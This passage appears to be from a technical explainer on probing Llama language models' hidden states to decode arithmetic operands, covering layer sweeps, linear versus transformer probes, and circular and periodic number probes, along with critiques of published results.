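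### Running a layer sweep

For the arithmetic questions, a sweep has five steps:

1. Fix the prompt format and the token position. Every prompt should end in the same token, so that the token itself gives away nothing about the numbers.
2. Run each prompt through the language model once and save the hidden state at that position after every layer. For 20,000 prompts and Llama 3.1 8B, this comes to about 2.6 billion numbers, or 5 gigabytes at 16 bits each.
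3. Train one probe per layer, with the same target, the same examples and the same training procedure.
4. Choose the layer whose probe has the lowest error on the validation set.
5. Measure that one probe's error on the test set.

Including the starting vectors in the sweep as layer zero provides a check for bugs. The last token's starting vector carries no information about the question, so the RMSE there should be no lower than the baseline of about 0.055. A lower error would suggest a bug, such as saving the state from the wrong position.

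The fourth step needs more validation data than one might expect. Dhanraj and Eliasmith used 200 validation problems, which contain 400 digits in each place. If the probe at one layer misreads 0.5% of the ones digits and the probe at the next layer misreads 1%, we would expect two errors and four, and chance could easily reverse the order. RMSE is steadier because every example contributes to it, so it is better for choosing the layer, even though the digit error matters more in the end.

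The layer has to be chosen without using the test set. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 linear probes on language and image models, at eight points inside each layer. They chose the best point for each model by comparing test accuracies, so they call it an "oracle" and treat its score as an upper bound. In a model with 32 layers, this selects the best of 256 probes, and part of that probe's lead will be due to chance.

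Layer numbers can also be confusing. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's description places the probe before the chosen layer, but their pseudocode applies it after that layer has run. The pseudocode also counts layers from 1, while much software counts from 0. "Layer 17" could therefore mean the state after 16, 17 or 18 layers, and at one point in his thesis Dhanraj calls it layer 16. Odonnat and colleagues count from 0 and round down, so "60% depth" in a 32-layer model is the layer numbered 18, which is the nineteenth to run. Stating how many layers have run before the recorded state would remove the ambiguity.

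Hidden states also differ in length (norm) from layer to layer. The probe's RMSEs are still comparable because its target is the same symbolic vector at every layer, but the training may not be comparable. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate behaves differently on long and short inputs, and a penalty on large weights has less effect on long inputs because they need only small weights. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, measured on the training examples, removes most of the difference.

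### The sweep on Llama 3.1 8B

Dhanraj and Eliasmith used ten operations in their 2025 study. They kept addition and integer division for the test set. The other eight were modulo, multiplication, greatest common divisor, least common multiple, the square of one number modulo the other, and bitwise AND, OR and XOR. Products and least common multiples can have more than three digits, so the dataset reduces them modulo 1000. In the target, that 1000 is part of the operation, not a number to decode.

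They trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers. The RMSE falls through the early layers, reaches a minimum at layer 17 and then rises. At layer 17, the probe misreads 0.49% of ones digits, 1.2% of tens digits and 0.57% of hundreds digits, where guessing would misread 90%. It never misidentifies any of the eight operations it was trained on.

An earlier preprint, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025), also reports the lowest error at layer 17, but with digit errors of 1.0%, 2.0% and 1.5%. The best layer therefore seems easier to reproduce than its error rate.

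There is some doubt about how much data the probe had. The published paper gives 20,000 training examples. Dhanraj repeats that figure in one chapter of the thesis, but in the next he writes that the same experiments used 10,000. The difference matters for a probe with 4,096 weights per output. If the hidden states were Gaussian and the probe an exact least-squares fit, its squared error on unseen examples would exceed the best possible by a factor of about

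$$1 + \frac{p}{n - p - 1}$$

where $p$ is the number of weights per output and $n$ the number of examples. The RMSE would then be about 12% above the best possible with 20,000 examples and 30% above it with 10,000. Neither assumption holds exactly, but anyone who tries to reproduce the digit errors should expect the answer to depend on which figure is right.

The sweep on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave the lowest errors at layers 12 to 15, in the last quarter of its 16 layers. In the larger model, layer 17 of 32 is just past the middle. Dhanraj and Eliasmith describe the two models' results as similar, but they aren't very similar in relative depth. A rule such as "probe halfway up" would have missed the smaller model's best layers, even though both models are from the same family and were tested on the same questions.

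### Why the error falls up to the middle

Dhanraj and Eliasmith attribute the high error in early layers to a lack of context, because attention has not yet brought enough of the question to the last token. In related experiments, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025, *All for One*) removed communication between tokens from parts of Llama 3 8B and checked whether the model could still do sums such as 42 + 20 − 15 in a single step.

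Their method removes communication between tokens in the first layers by replacing each token's hidden state with its average over many prompts that have the same token in the same position but random other numbers. The average preserves what all the prompts have in common, such as being a sum of three numbers, and removes any information about the other numbers in this particular sum. In the remaining layers, every token except the last may attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the prompt, and the last token may attend to the others for a limited number of layers.

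Faithfulness is the share of questions the intact model answers correctly that the reduced model also gets right. For sums of three numbers, removing communication between tokens from the first 15 layers kept faithfulness high, but removing it from the first 16 made faithfulness collapse. After the first 15 layers, the last token needed access to the other tokens in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from zero). With access in those two layers alone, faithfulness was 99.5%.

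A second experiment on the intact model supports the same two layers. When Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the others in layer 15 only, performance dropped sharply on every task. Doing the same in layer 16 hurt performance on all but two. Most of the 64 attention heads in these layers were dispensable. Among the heads that mattered, one attends mainly to the first number, one to the second and one to the third.

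This fits the arithmetic sweep well. On two of the four readings of "layer 17", the best hidden state is the first one after both transfers. At that point, the last token's state must contain all the information required, because the model can compute the sum without attending to earlier tokens again.

The match is weaker for the questions in the sweep than for sums of three numbers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Dhanraj and Eliasmith probed, the reduced version has a faithfulness of 99.5% for A + B + C but only 77% for A + B and 50% for A × B. All the questions in the sweep have two numbers, and many are harder than addition, so some of the transfer probably happens in other layers. The prompts also differ. Mamidanna and colleagues gave no worked examples, while each prompt in the sweep contains two other questions, so the model has to pick out the right two numbers at the last token.

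The best layer for one prompt format may not be the best for another. On Llama 3 8B, the reduced model answered questions of the form "What is the sum of A and B?" as well as the intact model did. Its faithfulness was 2% or less on word problems about cookies and on short Python programs, which need communication in other layers too. The timing of the transfer also varies between models. In two older models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B, the transfer had to start at about layer 9 and continue for seven or eight layers, and even then the reduced models reproduced only about two thirds of the correct additions. A sweep on those models would probably show an earlier and more gradual fall.

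The injectivity theorem implies that traces of both numbers reach the last token almost immediately. The experiments suggest that Llama 3 8B doesn't need these traces for simple sums. So the linear probe may fail in early layers because the traces are too faint for it to learn to read them from a limited number of examples, rather than because the encoding is complicated.

Blocking the last token's attention to the two numbers in layers 15 and 16 and repeating the sweep would test this. If the error at layer 17 stayed close to the error from always predicting the average target, the transfer in those two layers would explain the drop in error. If the error still dropped, information about the numbers would have to be reaching the last token another way.

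### Why the error rises afterwards

Dhanraj and Eliasmith believe the rise comes from the residual stream and normalisation. They think deep states mix the original problem with intermediate results, which makes the problem less prominent.

However, adding material to a hidden state doesn't by itself hide content from a linear probe. Suppose a hidden state had two coordinates and stored a digit in the first. If a later layer added a huge number to the second, a probe could still read the digit by giving the second coordinate a weight of zero. New material makes the digit harder to read only if it overlaps with the digit and the probe can't subtract it using other coordinates. The arithmetic content needs at most 61 of the 4,096 available dimensions, which leaves a lot of room for material that doesn't overlap with it, so the explanation also needs a reason for the overlap.

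Normalisation is an even less likely cause. Llama normalises a copy of the hidden state before the attention and feed-forward computations. This can change what later layers compute, but it doesn't act on the residual stream vector that the probe reads.

Another explanation is that the model replaces the question with the answer in the last token's hidden state. That state must eventually predict the next token, and the model no longer needs the two numbers once it has computed the result. Mamidanna and colleagues looked for the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate hidden state to show which tokens score highest. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer starts to appear reliably among the top three tokens at about layer 24. If the layers after 17 also remove the numbers as they compute the result, the probe's error will rise.

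Modulo questions can test whether the answer replaces the question in deep layers. When the first number is smaller than the second, as in "842 mod 910", the answer is the first number. This is true of about half the modulo questions if both numbers are random. Llama 3.1 8B answers 53.5% of modulo questions correctly without help, so it may well get most of this easy half right. If the answer does replace the question, the first number should remain readable in deep layers when it is also the answer and fade otherwise.

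A third possibility is that the content is still there in linear form but the trained probe fits it poorly. Overfitting contributes to the error, since in Dhanraj's thesis the validation error climbs steeply after layer 17 with 1,000 examples and much less with 10,000. But according to the least-squares formula above, overfitting at 10,000 or 20,000 examples multiplies the error by the same factor at every layer, so it would steepen an existing rise without creating one. Gradient descent could create one, because it learns slowly along directions in which the hidden states vary little. If later layers add large variations in other directions, the variation along the directions that hold the digits becomes small by comparison, and training may stop before the probe has learned to use them.

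The additive structure of the residual stream makes it possible to separate these explanations. Let $W$ be the probe trained on the state after 17 layers, and apply it without retraining to the state after $n$ layers:

$$W h_n = W h_{17} + \sum_{k=17}^{n-1} W f_k(h_k)$$

The first term is the original prediction. The sum is what the later layers add along the directions that the probe reads, and a researcher can compute it separately for each layer and each digit. The three explanations predict different results:

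| Cause of the rise | Layer-17 probe applied to deeper states | Exact least-squares fit with many more examples |
|---|---|---|
| New material overlaps with the numbers | The scores of all digits scatter around their old values | The rise remains |
| The answer replaces the numbers | The correct digit's score falls consistently | The rise remains |
| The deeper probes fit poorly | It may do better than the probes trained on the deeper states | The rise disappears |

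If the old probe has a lower error on unseen deep states than a new probe trained on deep states, the new probe can't be the best linear one. A higher error would be less informative, because the layers might have moved the digits to new directions. The old probe would then fail even though the digits were as easy to decode as before.

Published results don't settle what causes the rise. It shrinks in the thesis, which is evidence for poor fitting, but it is still present in the main sweep, which used a larger training set. Replacement by the answer seems the most plausible cause of the remaining rise, since the model must compute the answer in roughly those layers. Nobody appears to have checked whether the model also cancels the operands.

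### The injection map's error and vector length

Dhanraj and Eliasmith also trained an injection map at each layer to reconstruct the hidden state from the probe's symbolic vector. Its error rises steadily with depth, with no minimum in the middle layers. They attribute this to the hidden states becoming more complex, which makes them harder to reproduce with a linear map.

Here the raw RMSE is misleading, because the target is now the hidden state, which changes in size from layer to layer. If $s_n$ is the typical standard deviation of a coordinate across prompts after $n$ layers, and $R_n^2$ is the share of the variance that the map explains, then

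$$\text{RMSE}_n = s_n \sqrt{1 - R_n^2}$$

Suppose a map explains 60% of the variance at two layers, but the target's standard deviation is 0.1 at the first and 0.4 at the second. The RMSE is then four times as large at the second layer (0.253) as at the first (0.063), even though the map is equally good at both.

Growing vectors could therefore produce the whole curve, as long as the differences between prompts grow too. If the vectors got longer only because the same constant was added to each one, a map with a constant term could reproduce that constant without error. Von Strauss found that hidden states in Llama 3 models get longer with depth, and Nikolaou and colleagues found that the closest pairs of last-token states in Llama 3.1 8B also move apart. These findings make growth in $s_n$ likely.

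The error must rise at the start of the stack, whether or not the hidden states become less linear. The last token's starting vector is the same for every prompt, so $s_0$ is zero and a map that always outputs this vector has no error. Attention then adds information that differs between prompts, including facts about the worked examples and other details that the symbolic vector leaves out.

In the smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, the injection error stays near zero through layer 14. This is probably because the hidden state's coordinates are small until the last layers, so even a poor reconstruction has a small RMSE. A linear map is unlikely to rebuild almost the entire hidden state from 61 directions of content at so many layers.

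Plotting $1 - R_n^2$, the unexplained share of the variance, instead of the RMSE would show how much of the rise remains once the change in scale is removed. If this share also increased with depth after the operands had reached the last token, that would support Dhanraj and Eliasmith's explanation, though not conclusively, because the share also increases when later layers add material unrelated to the operands, however simple that material is.

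### Best layers for other content

In language models, the best layer is often near the middle, even for tasks that have little to do with arithmetic. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They used 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with an average improvement of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The researchers suggest that the middle layers have discarded low-level noise but still contain enough information, while the last layer can become too specialised in predicting the next token.

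Odonnat and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged the hidden states over all text tokens instead of reading the last one. The middle layers still performed best, even though averaging doesn't require the content to reach any particular position. A minimum in the middle layers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that attention has just moved something to the last token. The blocking experiments on Llama 3 8B are much better evidence of this.

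The best depth in Odonnat and colleagues' experiments was about 70% for the Qwen3 models and 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Probing the residual stream at a fixed 60% depth instead of the last layer raised average accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for Llama 3 8B but lowered it by 1.1 points for the 1B model, which also had unusually late best layers in the arithmetic sweep. In image models, the best place to probe was most often in the final layer.

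Where in the layer the probe reads can matter as much as which layer it reads. For language models, the best results came from the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward network, and never from the residual stream. At 60% depth, this vector outperformed the last layer's residual stream in all nine models, by 2.4 points on average. Always using it captured 86% of the gain available from the best layer and position, compared with 39% for the best layer of the residual stream. Part of the advantage may come from easier training, because normalisation gives all the inputs a similar scale. Adding this vector to a sweep would take little extra compute. The arithmetic study used only the residual stream, so there may be a better place to read the digits.

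The best layer can depend on the content being decoded, even at a single token. In the arithmetic prompts, the two numbers are easiest to decode at about layer 17, while in the closely related Llama 3 8B the answer can be read with the logit lens only from about layer 24. The logit lens isn't trained, so a linear probe fitted to the answer might work at a somewhat earlier layer. A researcher who wants both the question and the answer should still run a separate sweep for each and plot the error for each slot, because the layer with the lowest average error may not be the best layer for any slot.

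## Reading every token with a small transformer probe

A linear probe on the last token works only at layers where Llama's attention has already moved information about the question into that token's hidden state. In chapter 8 of his thesis, Dhanraj removes this dependence by giving the probe the hidden states of every token at one layer. The new probe is a small transformer, and it works best at layer 2, while the linear probe works best at layer 17. Dhanraj and Eliasmith present the same approach in their 2026 workshop paper.

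Long prompts were the main reason for switching to a transformer probe. A linear probe on the last token works only if the language model has stored all the needed information in that token's state, and the amount to store grows with the prompt. A probe that reads every token can pick up each number at that number's own position.

### How the probe works

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the input is a table $X$ with $n$ rows, one hidden state of 4,096 numbers per row. The probe processes it in four steps:

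1. A matrix shortens every row to 512 numbers.
2. A few transformer layers process the rows. In each layer, eight attention heads move information between rows. A feed-forward network then widens each row to 2,048 numbers, applies the smooth activation function GELU and narrows the row to 512 again.
3. The probe keeps the last row and discards the others.
4. A second matrix turns that row into the symbolic vector of 2,048 numbers.

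In symbols, with $T_l$ for the probe's own layers and $z_{L,n}$ for the last row after all $L$ of them:

$$Z_0 = XW_{\text{in}}, \qquad Z_l = T_l(Z_{l-1}), \qquad \hat{x} = z_{L,n}W_{\text{out}}$$

Because of the third step, the probe's attention has to bring both numbers and the operation to the last row. Llama's attention also does this as part of the model's computation, but the probe's attention weights are trained only for this task. The last row's 512 entries are more than enough for the content, which needs only 61 directions.

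Dhanraj describes four transformer layers and gives a total of 9.4 million trainable weights. These figures don't fit together. Each layer needs four matrices of 512 × 512 for attention and two of 512 × 2,048 for the feed-forward network. Leaving out constants and normalisation, which add only a few thousand weights per layer, the total is

$$4096 \cdot 512 + L\,(4 \cdot 512^2 + 2 \cdot 512 \cdot 2048) + 512 \cdot 2048 \approx 3.15\,(L+1) \text{ million}$$

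Four layers would therefore need about 15.7 million weights. Two layers need 9.4 million, but so do four layers with feed-forward networks only 512 wide, so we can't tell from the total which part of the description is wrong. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both configurations, because each additional layer lets the probe do another round of its own computation.

As Dhanraj notes, the total is similar to the linear probe's 8.4 million weights, but the transformer probe is more flexible. The linear probe can do no more than regressions with about 280,000 weights, a restriction the transformer probe doesn't have. The transformer probe also applies most of its weights at every token. On a 50-token prompt, the two-layer version does about 50 times as much arithmetic as the linear probe, though this is still very little compared with the arithmetic needed to run Llama.

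### The comparison with the linear probe

Dhanraj made the task harder than in the main study in two ways. He trained both probes on only 1,000 examples, because storing the hidden states of every token for 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each would take about 260 gigabytes instead of 5. He also varied the wording. A question about a squared number could appear as "12^2 mod 35", "What is 12 squared mod 35?", "Compute 12 squared modulo 35." or in one of two other forms.

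The linear probe at layer 17 misread an average of 0.59 digits per three-digit number, or about 20% of digits. The transformer probe at layer 2 misread an average of 0.032, or about 1.1% of digits. Neighbouring layers did about as well, with the lowest digit errors around layers 17 and 19 for the linear probe and around layers 1 and 2 for the transformer probe.

The linear probe did far better in the main study, where it had one wording and at least 10,000 examples. Its errors on the ones, tens and hundreds digits at layer 17 add up to 0.023 digits per number, slightly less than the transformer probe's 0.032. The gap in the new comparison is therefore good evidence that the transformer probe works better with few examples and mixed wordings. It does little to show that the last token's state lacks the digits or that a linear probe can't read them there.

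The thesis also tests full systems that write the computed answer back into Llama. The system with the transformer probe answered 93.1% of questions correctly, compared with 53.6% for the one with the linear probe and 30.7% for Llama alone. These averages include addition and integer division, which were not in either probe's training data. On the eight trained operations, the averages are 95.5%, 48.9% and 19.3%, respectively.

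| Operation | Llama alone | With linear probe | With transformer probe | Fewest test questions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 4.8% | 23.8% | 100% | 21 |
| Square modulo | 8.3% | 8.3% | 100% | 12 |
| Greatest common divisor | 73.1% | 100% | 100% | 26 |
| Modulo | 50.0% | 69.6% | 87.0% | 46 |
| Bitwise OR | 7.7% | 46.2% | 76.9% | 13 |
| Integer division (not trained) | 52.8% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 36 |

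The last column estimates the number of questions for each operation by giving the smallest number that could produce all three scores. For example, a score of 8.3% looks like 1 right answer in 12, and 7.7% looks like 1 in 13. The estimates for all ten operations add up to 278, though multiples of them would also fit. If the transformer version got 10 of 13 bitwise OR questions right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 46% to 95%. Small differences between operations therefore mean very little, but the difference between the averages is much too large to be chance.

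The transformer probe did not improve results on greatest common divisors, where the linear version already scored 100%. Misreading a digit matters less for this operation, because about 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1 and the misread pair often does too. Among the other trained operations, the smallest gain was 17 points, on modulo. The transformer probe read more than 99% of the digits in modulo questions correctly, so most of the wrong answers must come from a later step. Dhanraj suspects that changing one token's hidden state at one layer isn't always enough to steer Llama's calculation.

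He treats the 66.7% on integer division as a sign that the system generalises to new operations, but this is hard to reconcile with how the system works. It should not intervene when it meets an unfamiliar operation, so its score should equal Llama's own 52.8%. A higher score means either that the system intervened on some of these questions or that the versions answered different questions. If there were 36 questions, the scores differ by only five answers.

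### From digit errors to wrong answers

Multiplication is a good place to compare digit errors with answers, because almost any misread digit changes the last three digits of the product and Llama rarely gets the answer by itself. If each digit is wrong with a probability of 0.59/3, independently of the others, the linear probe gets all six right in

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.59}{3}\right)^6 \approx 27\%$$

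of questions. The linear version's accuracy on multiplication was 23.8%, so misread digits are enough to explain nearly all of its failures. The agreement is looser than it looks, since 5 right answers out of 21 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 8% and 47%. The same calculation for the transformer probe gives 94%, close to its average of 95.5% on the trained operations.

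Digit errors can't explain every difference between the two versions. The linear version reads and writes at layer 17, while the transformer version does both at layer 2. Dhanraj credits the gain to better decoding because both versions use the same kind of injection map and the same Python code, but the injection map also writes the answer at a different layer in each version.

The square-modulo results suggest that this matters. In the main study, the linear version answered only 58.9% of these questions correctly, although digit errors averaged over all operations were around 1% or less. Unless the probe read square-modulo questions unusually badly, most of those failures came from writing the answer back. The transformer version, whose digit error is no lower, answered all 12 questions correctly, which would happen only about once in 600 attempts if its true accuracy were still 58.9%.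 Accuracy fell on bitwise OR, from 97.6% in the main study to 76.9%, and on modulo, from 98.7% to 87.0%. The wording of the questions also changed, so this isn't a clean comparison of layers. Still, the scores of 93.1% and 53.6% compare two whole systems, and digit error is the better measure of the probes.

It would be easy to separate the two effects. As Dhanraj and Eliasmith point out, the system can write the answer at a different layer from the one where it read the question. In a single run of the model, it could read at layer 2 with the transformer probe and write at layer 17. The digits would then be about 99% right, and any remaining difference from the 93.1% would come from the place of writing. Reading early helps here because the answer is ready before most of the model has run, whereas a system that reads at layer 17 would have to start again to write at layer 2.

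### Why the best layer moves

Each operand is a single token, so its starting vector already determines all three digits. In the early layers, the last token's state lacks a usable copy of the two numbers. The transformer probe doesn't need that copy, because it takes the states at the numbers' own positions as input and gathers the information itself.

This explains why early layers work. They probably work better than later ones because a token's early hidden states vary less between prompts. Lost information is a less likely cause, since in theory the hidden states of all tokens together lose almost none with depth. Before the first layer, "842" has the same vector in every prompt. Each layer then adds information that depends on the earlier part of the question, and a probe trained on 1,000 examples has to learn which part of the variation to ignore. Consistent with this, the probe's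 validation error rises in deeper layers, and Dhanraj found that doubling the training data made the rise smaller.

The probe can't have succeeded just by memorising which vector belongs to which number. A thousand questions contain 2,000 labelled operands. If these come evenly from the numbers 0 to 999, about 13.5% of the numbers never appear. A probe that knew every number it had met, and guessed the rest, would misread

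$$0.135 \times 2.7 \approx 0.37$$

of the three digits on average, more than ten times the actual figure of 0.032. Llama's vectors for numbers that share a digit must therefore have something in common that carries over to numbers the probe has never met. Reading the operands also carries over to unfamiliar operations. For addition and integer division, Dhanraj reports that the transformer probe still read more than 90% of the digits correctly.

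The starting vectors vary least, but the lowest errors came one or two layers later, possibly because of the probe's design. Llama's starting vectors contain no information about position, which its attention adds as the model runs. Dhanraj's description of the probe mentions no position vectors either. Without them, a transformer with attention in both directions treats its input as an unordered collection of rows. Given the starting vectors, such a probe would produce the same output for "842 mod 910" and "910 mod 842", because only the last row has a special role and that row is the same in both.

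Such a probe could detect which digits occur but not which number comes first. It would have to choose between two candidates for each slot and would be wrong about 45% of the time, or on an average of 1.35 out of three digits. The two worked examples in the main study's prompts would add four numbers to choose from. After Llama's first layer, the state at the second number can depend on the first number and how far back it is, so the hidden states can then encode the order.

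Two quick experiments would test this. The first would train the transformer probe on the starting vectors, where the error should be very high. The second would add position vectors to the probe's input, which should reduce that error sharply. If both predictions hold, the best layer is 1 or 2 partly because the probe's input leaves out positions, and a slightly different probe would do best at layer zero.

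It isn't clear whether the original sweeps included the starting vectors. vdhanraj published the main study's linear probes as one 554-megabyte file in *neurosymbolic-llm*, a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At two bytes per weight, the file would hold 33 matrices of 8.4 million weights each, one more matrix than Llama has layers. The extra probe could belong to the starting vectors or to the final output. As with layer 17, the numbering is therefore uncertain, and "layer 2" could mean the state after one, two or three layers.

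### Two changes at once

The transformer probe differs from the linear one in two respects. It has access to all tokens, and it can compute nonlinear functions of them. A full comparison would need four probes, and the thesis has two of them:

| | Last token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.59 of 3 digits wrong, layer 17 | missing |
| Nonlinear | missing | 0.032 of 3 digits wrong, layer 2 |

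Access to all tokens almost certainly explains most of the shift to an earlier layer, since in Llama little of the information needed for simple sums seems to reach the last token before layer 15. Nonlinear capacity might let a probe use the weak signals that arrive earlier, but it's unlikely to make them as easy to read as the numbers' own tokens.

The fall in error is harder to explain. The linear probe was at a disadvantage because it had 4,096 weights per output and only 1,000 examples. A nonlinear probe on the last token would show how much of the gap comes from capacity. The simplest way to build one is to give the same transformer probe only the last row. With one row, attention reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix, so the probe becomes an ordinary multilayer network with the same number of weights. If its error at layer 17 stayed near 0.59, capacity alone would help little.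 If the error fell to about 0.03, access to other tokens would explain the shift to an earlier layer but not the lower error.

A linear probe on all tokens is harder to design because the numbers appear at different positions when the wording varies. If the tokens' hidden states were joined end to end, the same weights would apply to different words in different prompts. A short program could instead find the two numbers in the text and pass the hidden state of each to the same small matrix, which predicts three digits. This gives 2,000 training cases from 1,000 questions. The result would be useless as a decoder, because the program has to read the numbers from the text first, but it would show whether a number's digits are linear in that number's own hidden state. If they are, the transformer probe needs its nonlinear capacity mainly to find the right tokens and keep the two numbers separate.

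The transformer probe still takes all its input from one layer. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) removes this restriction too. It studies GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. It builds symbolic approximations, based on tensor products, of the hidden states of every input token at every layer. It then replaces the original states with these approximations and checks whether the model still answers correctly. This test does not involve choosing a best layer, and the symbolic description has to work at every layer at once. Unlike a probe, the method starts from the symbols and rebuilds the hidden states.

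### Longer numbers

Much of layer 2's advantage depends on each three-digit number being a single token. Llama 3 divides longer numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 8429 becomes "842" and "9", and 842910 becomes "842" and "910". The 8 stands for eight thousand in the first number and eight hundred thousand in the second. The hidden state at "842" can't encode which value applies at any layer, because the rest of the number comes later in the prompt.

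A probe for longer numbers therefore has to combine neighbouring tokens, even to determine a digit's place value. The transformer probe can do this with attention if it can distinguish the order of the tokens. The task is easier when every number in a dataset has the same length, because the first token then always covers the same places.

The workshop paper includes experiments with four-digit and six-digit numbers. Dhanraj and Eliasmith report that the transformer probe stays substantially more robust than the linear one as the input gets longer. If robustness here means correct answers, part of the result would follow from the number of digits alone. Suppose that both probes kept the error per digit they had on three-digit numbers, and that errors were independent. They would then read every digit of both operands correctly in these shares of questions:

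| Digits per number | Linear probe | Transformer probe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 94% |
| 4 | 17% | 92% |
| 6 | 7% | 88% |

The transformer probe's lead grows from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 12 even though neither probe gets worse at reading a digit, so the error per digit is a better test of whether the last token becomes a bottleneck. If it does, the linear probe's error per digit should rise with the length of the numbers, and the transformer probe's should rise much less.

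## Probes between the two: multilayer, periodic and attention probes

The transformer probe adds several abilities to a linear probe, and simpler probes can add them one at a time. A periodic probe builds in the repeating structure that the researcher expects the content to have, a multilayer probe can multiply features of one hidden state, and an attention probe can learn how much weight to give each token. If a simpler probe does as well as the transformer probe, its success is easier to interpret because it had fewer ways to compute the answer itself.

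### Circles for digits

Some models seem to store digits on a circle, with 9 next to 0 as on a dial. A circular probe uses a matrix $P$ with two rows to send the hidden state $h$ to a point in the plane, and reads the digit from the point's angle:

$$P h \approx \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{10}\right), \qquad \hat{t} = \tfrac{10}{2\pi}\,\text{angle}(P h)$$

Here $t$ is the true digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained one such probe per digit on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for validation, and took the hidden state at the number's last token. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over layers from 3 upwards. Mistral, unlike Llama 3, splits numbers into single digits, so the result doesn't depend on one way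 of splitting them.

When Levy and Geva wrote the same numbers in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%. A probe that represented the whole value on a single circle identified less than 1% of numbers correctly. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a little noise is enough to make the probe pick the wrong one.

Whether a linear probe can read a circle depends on its target. Suppose the hidden state contains exactly the cosine and sine of the digit's angle $\theta$. A regression that predicts the digit as a single number gives $4.5 - \cos\theta - 3.08\sin\theta$, which rounds to the correct digit for at most one of the ten. A regression on one-hot labels gives candidate $k$ the score

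$$0.1 + 0.2\cos\frac{2\pi(k - t)}{10}$$

which is always highest at the correct digit. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's linear probe amounts to regressions on one-hot labels, so it can read digits from a circle too. The circular probe's advantage is its size. It has 8,192 weights per digit, compared with 40,960 for ten separate scores, which should help when examples are scarce. The margin is small, though: the correct digit scores 0.30 and its neighbours 0.26.

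A fair test of the circular shape needs to compare a circular probe with a classifier that gives each of the ten digits its own score. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses both to decode digits, along with a regression that rounds its output and a two-layer network.

Not every model has the circle. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used a circular probe to predict the last digit from the starting vectors of two transformers trained on addition. The probe was 84% accurate for the model trained on nine-digit numbers but only 11% accurate, about chance, for the one trained on three-digit numbers.

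### Sine waves for whole numbers

Reading a whole number directly is harder because there are a thousand possible values. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) did this for the starting vectors of the tokens 0 to 999. Each number has only one starting vector, so a number in the test set cannot also occur in training. An ordinary classifier learns a separate row of weights for each number, so it would have no useful row for a number that was not in the training set.

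Their probe calculates the rows instead of learning them separately:

$$\text{score}(n) = (W_{\text{out}}\, s_n)^\top (W_{\text{in}}\, h)$$

The vector $s_n$ holds the values of a fixed set of sines and cosines at the number $n$. $W_{\text{in}}$ reduces the hidden state to 100 dimensions, and $W_{\text{out}}$ does the same for $s_n$. Because every number has its own $s_n$, the probe can score numbers that were not in its training data.

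Suppose that the vector for 842 contains waves with periods of 10, 100 and 1000. The probe could then give candidate $n$ the score

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(n-842)}{10} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi(n-842)}{100} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi(n-842)}{1000}$$

This is 3 at 842 and about 2.81 at 843, 852 or 942. The long wave gives the number's approximate position, and the short one distinguishes it from its neighbours. A single circle for the whole value fails because it has only the long wave.

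In 20-fold cross-validation, the probe was almost perfectly accurate on held-out numbers for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on vectors assigned to the wrong numbers. Earlier probes predicted the logarithm of the value with low accuracy, and adding layers to them did not help much, so what the probe was trained to predict mattered more than its capacity.

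Kadlčík and colleagues refute the claim that a number's value, or its logarithm, lies along one direction in the hidden state. They say their result also contradicts the broader earlier finding that models encode numbers linearly, but their own scores are linear in the hidden state.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its starting vectors show little of the wave pattern and the probe decoded them poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A periodic probe can fail even on a model that adds accurately.

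In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the method to hidden states at every layer of six models. Their probe learns the frequency, phase and amplitude of a single sine wave for each feature. They took numbers from natural text about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking, and tested the probe on numbers missing from the training set. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and most of the weak results were in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on the others.

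At the number's own token, the choice among the middle layers hardly matters. The sharp minimum at layer 17 in the arithmetic sweep was measured at the last token of the prompt, and the model has to move information about the numbers there before a probe can decode it.

Probes trained on natural text decoded numbers in both natural text and artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the arithmetic prompts did badly on natural text. Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained their arithmetic probes on templates, so those probes would probably need new training data before anyone used them on ordinary writing.

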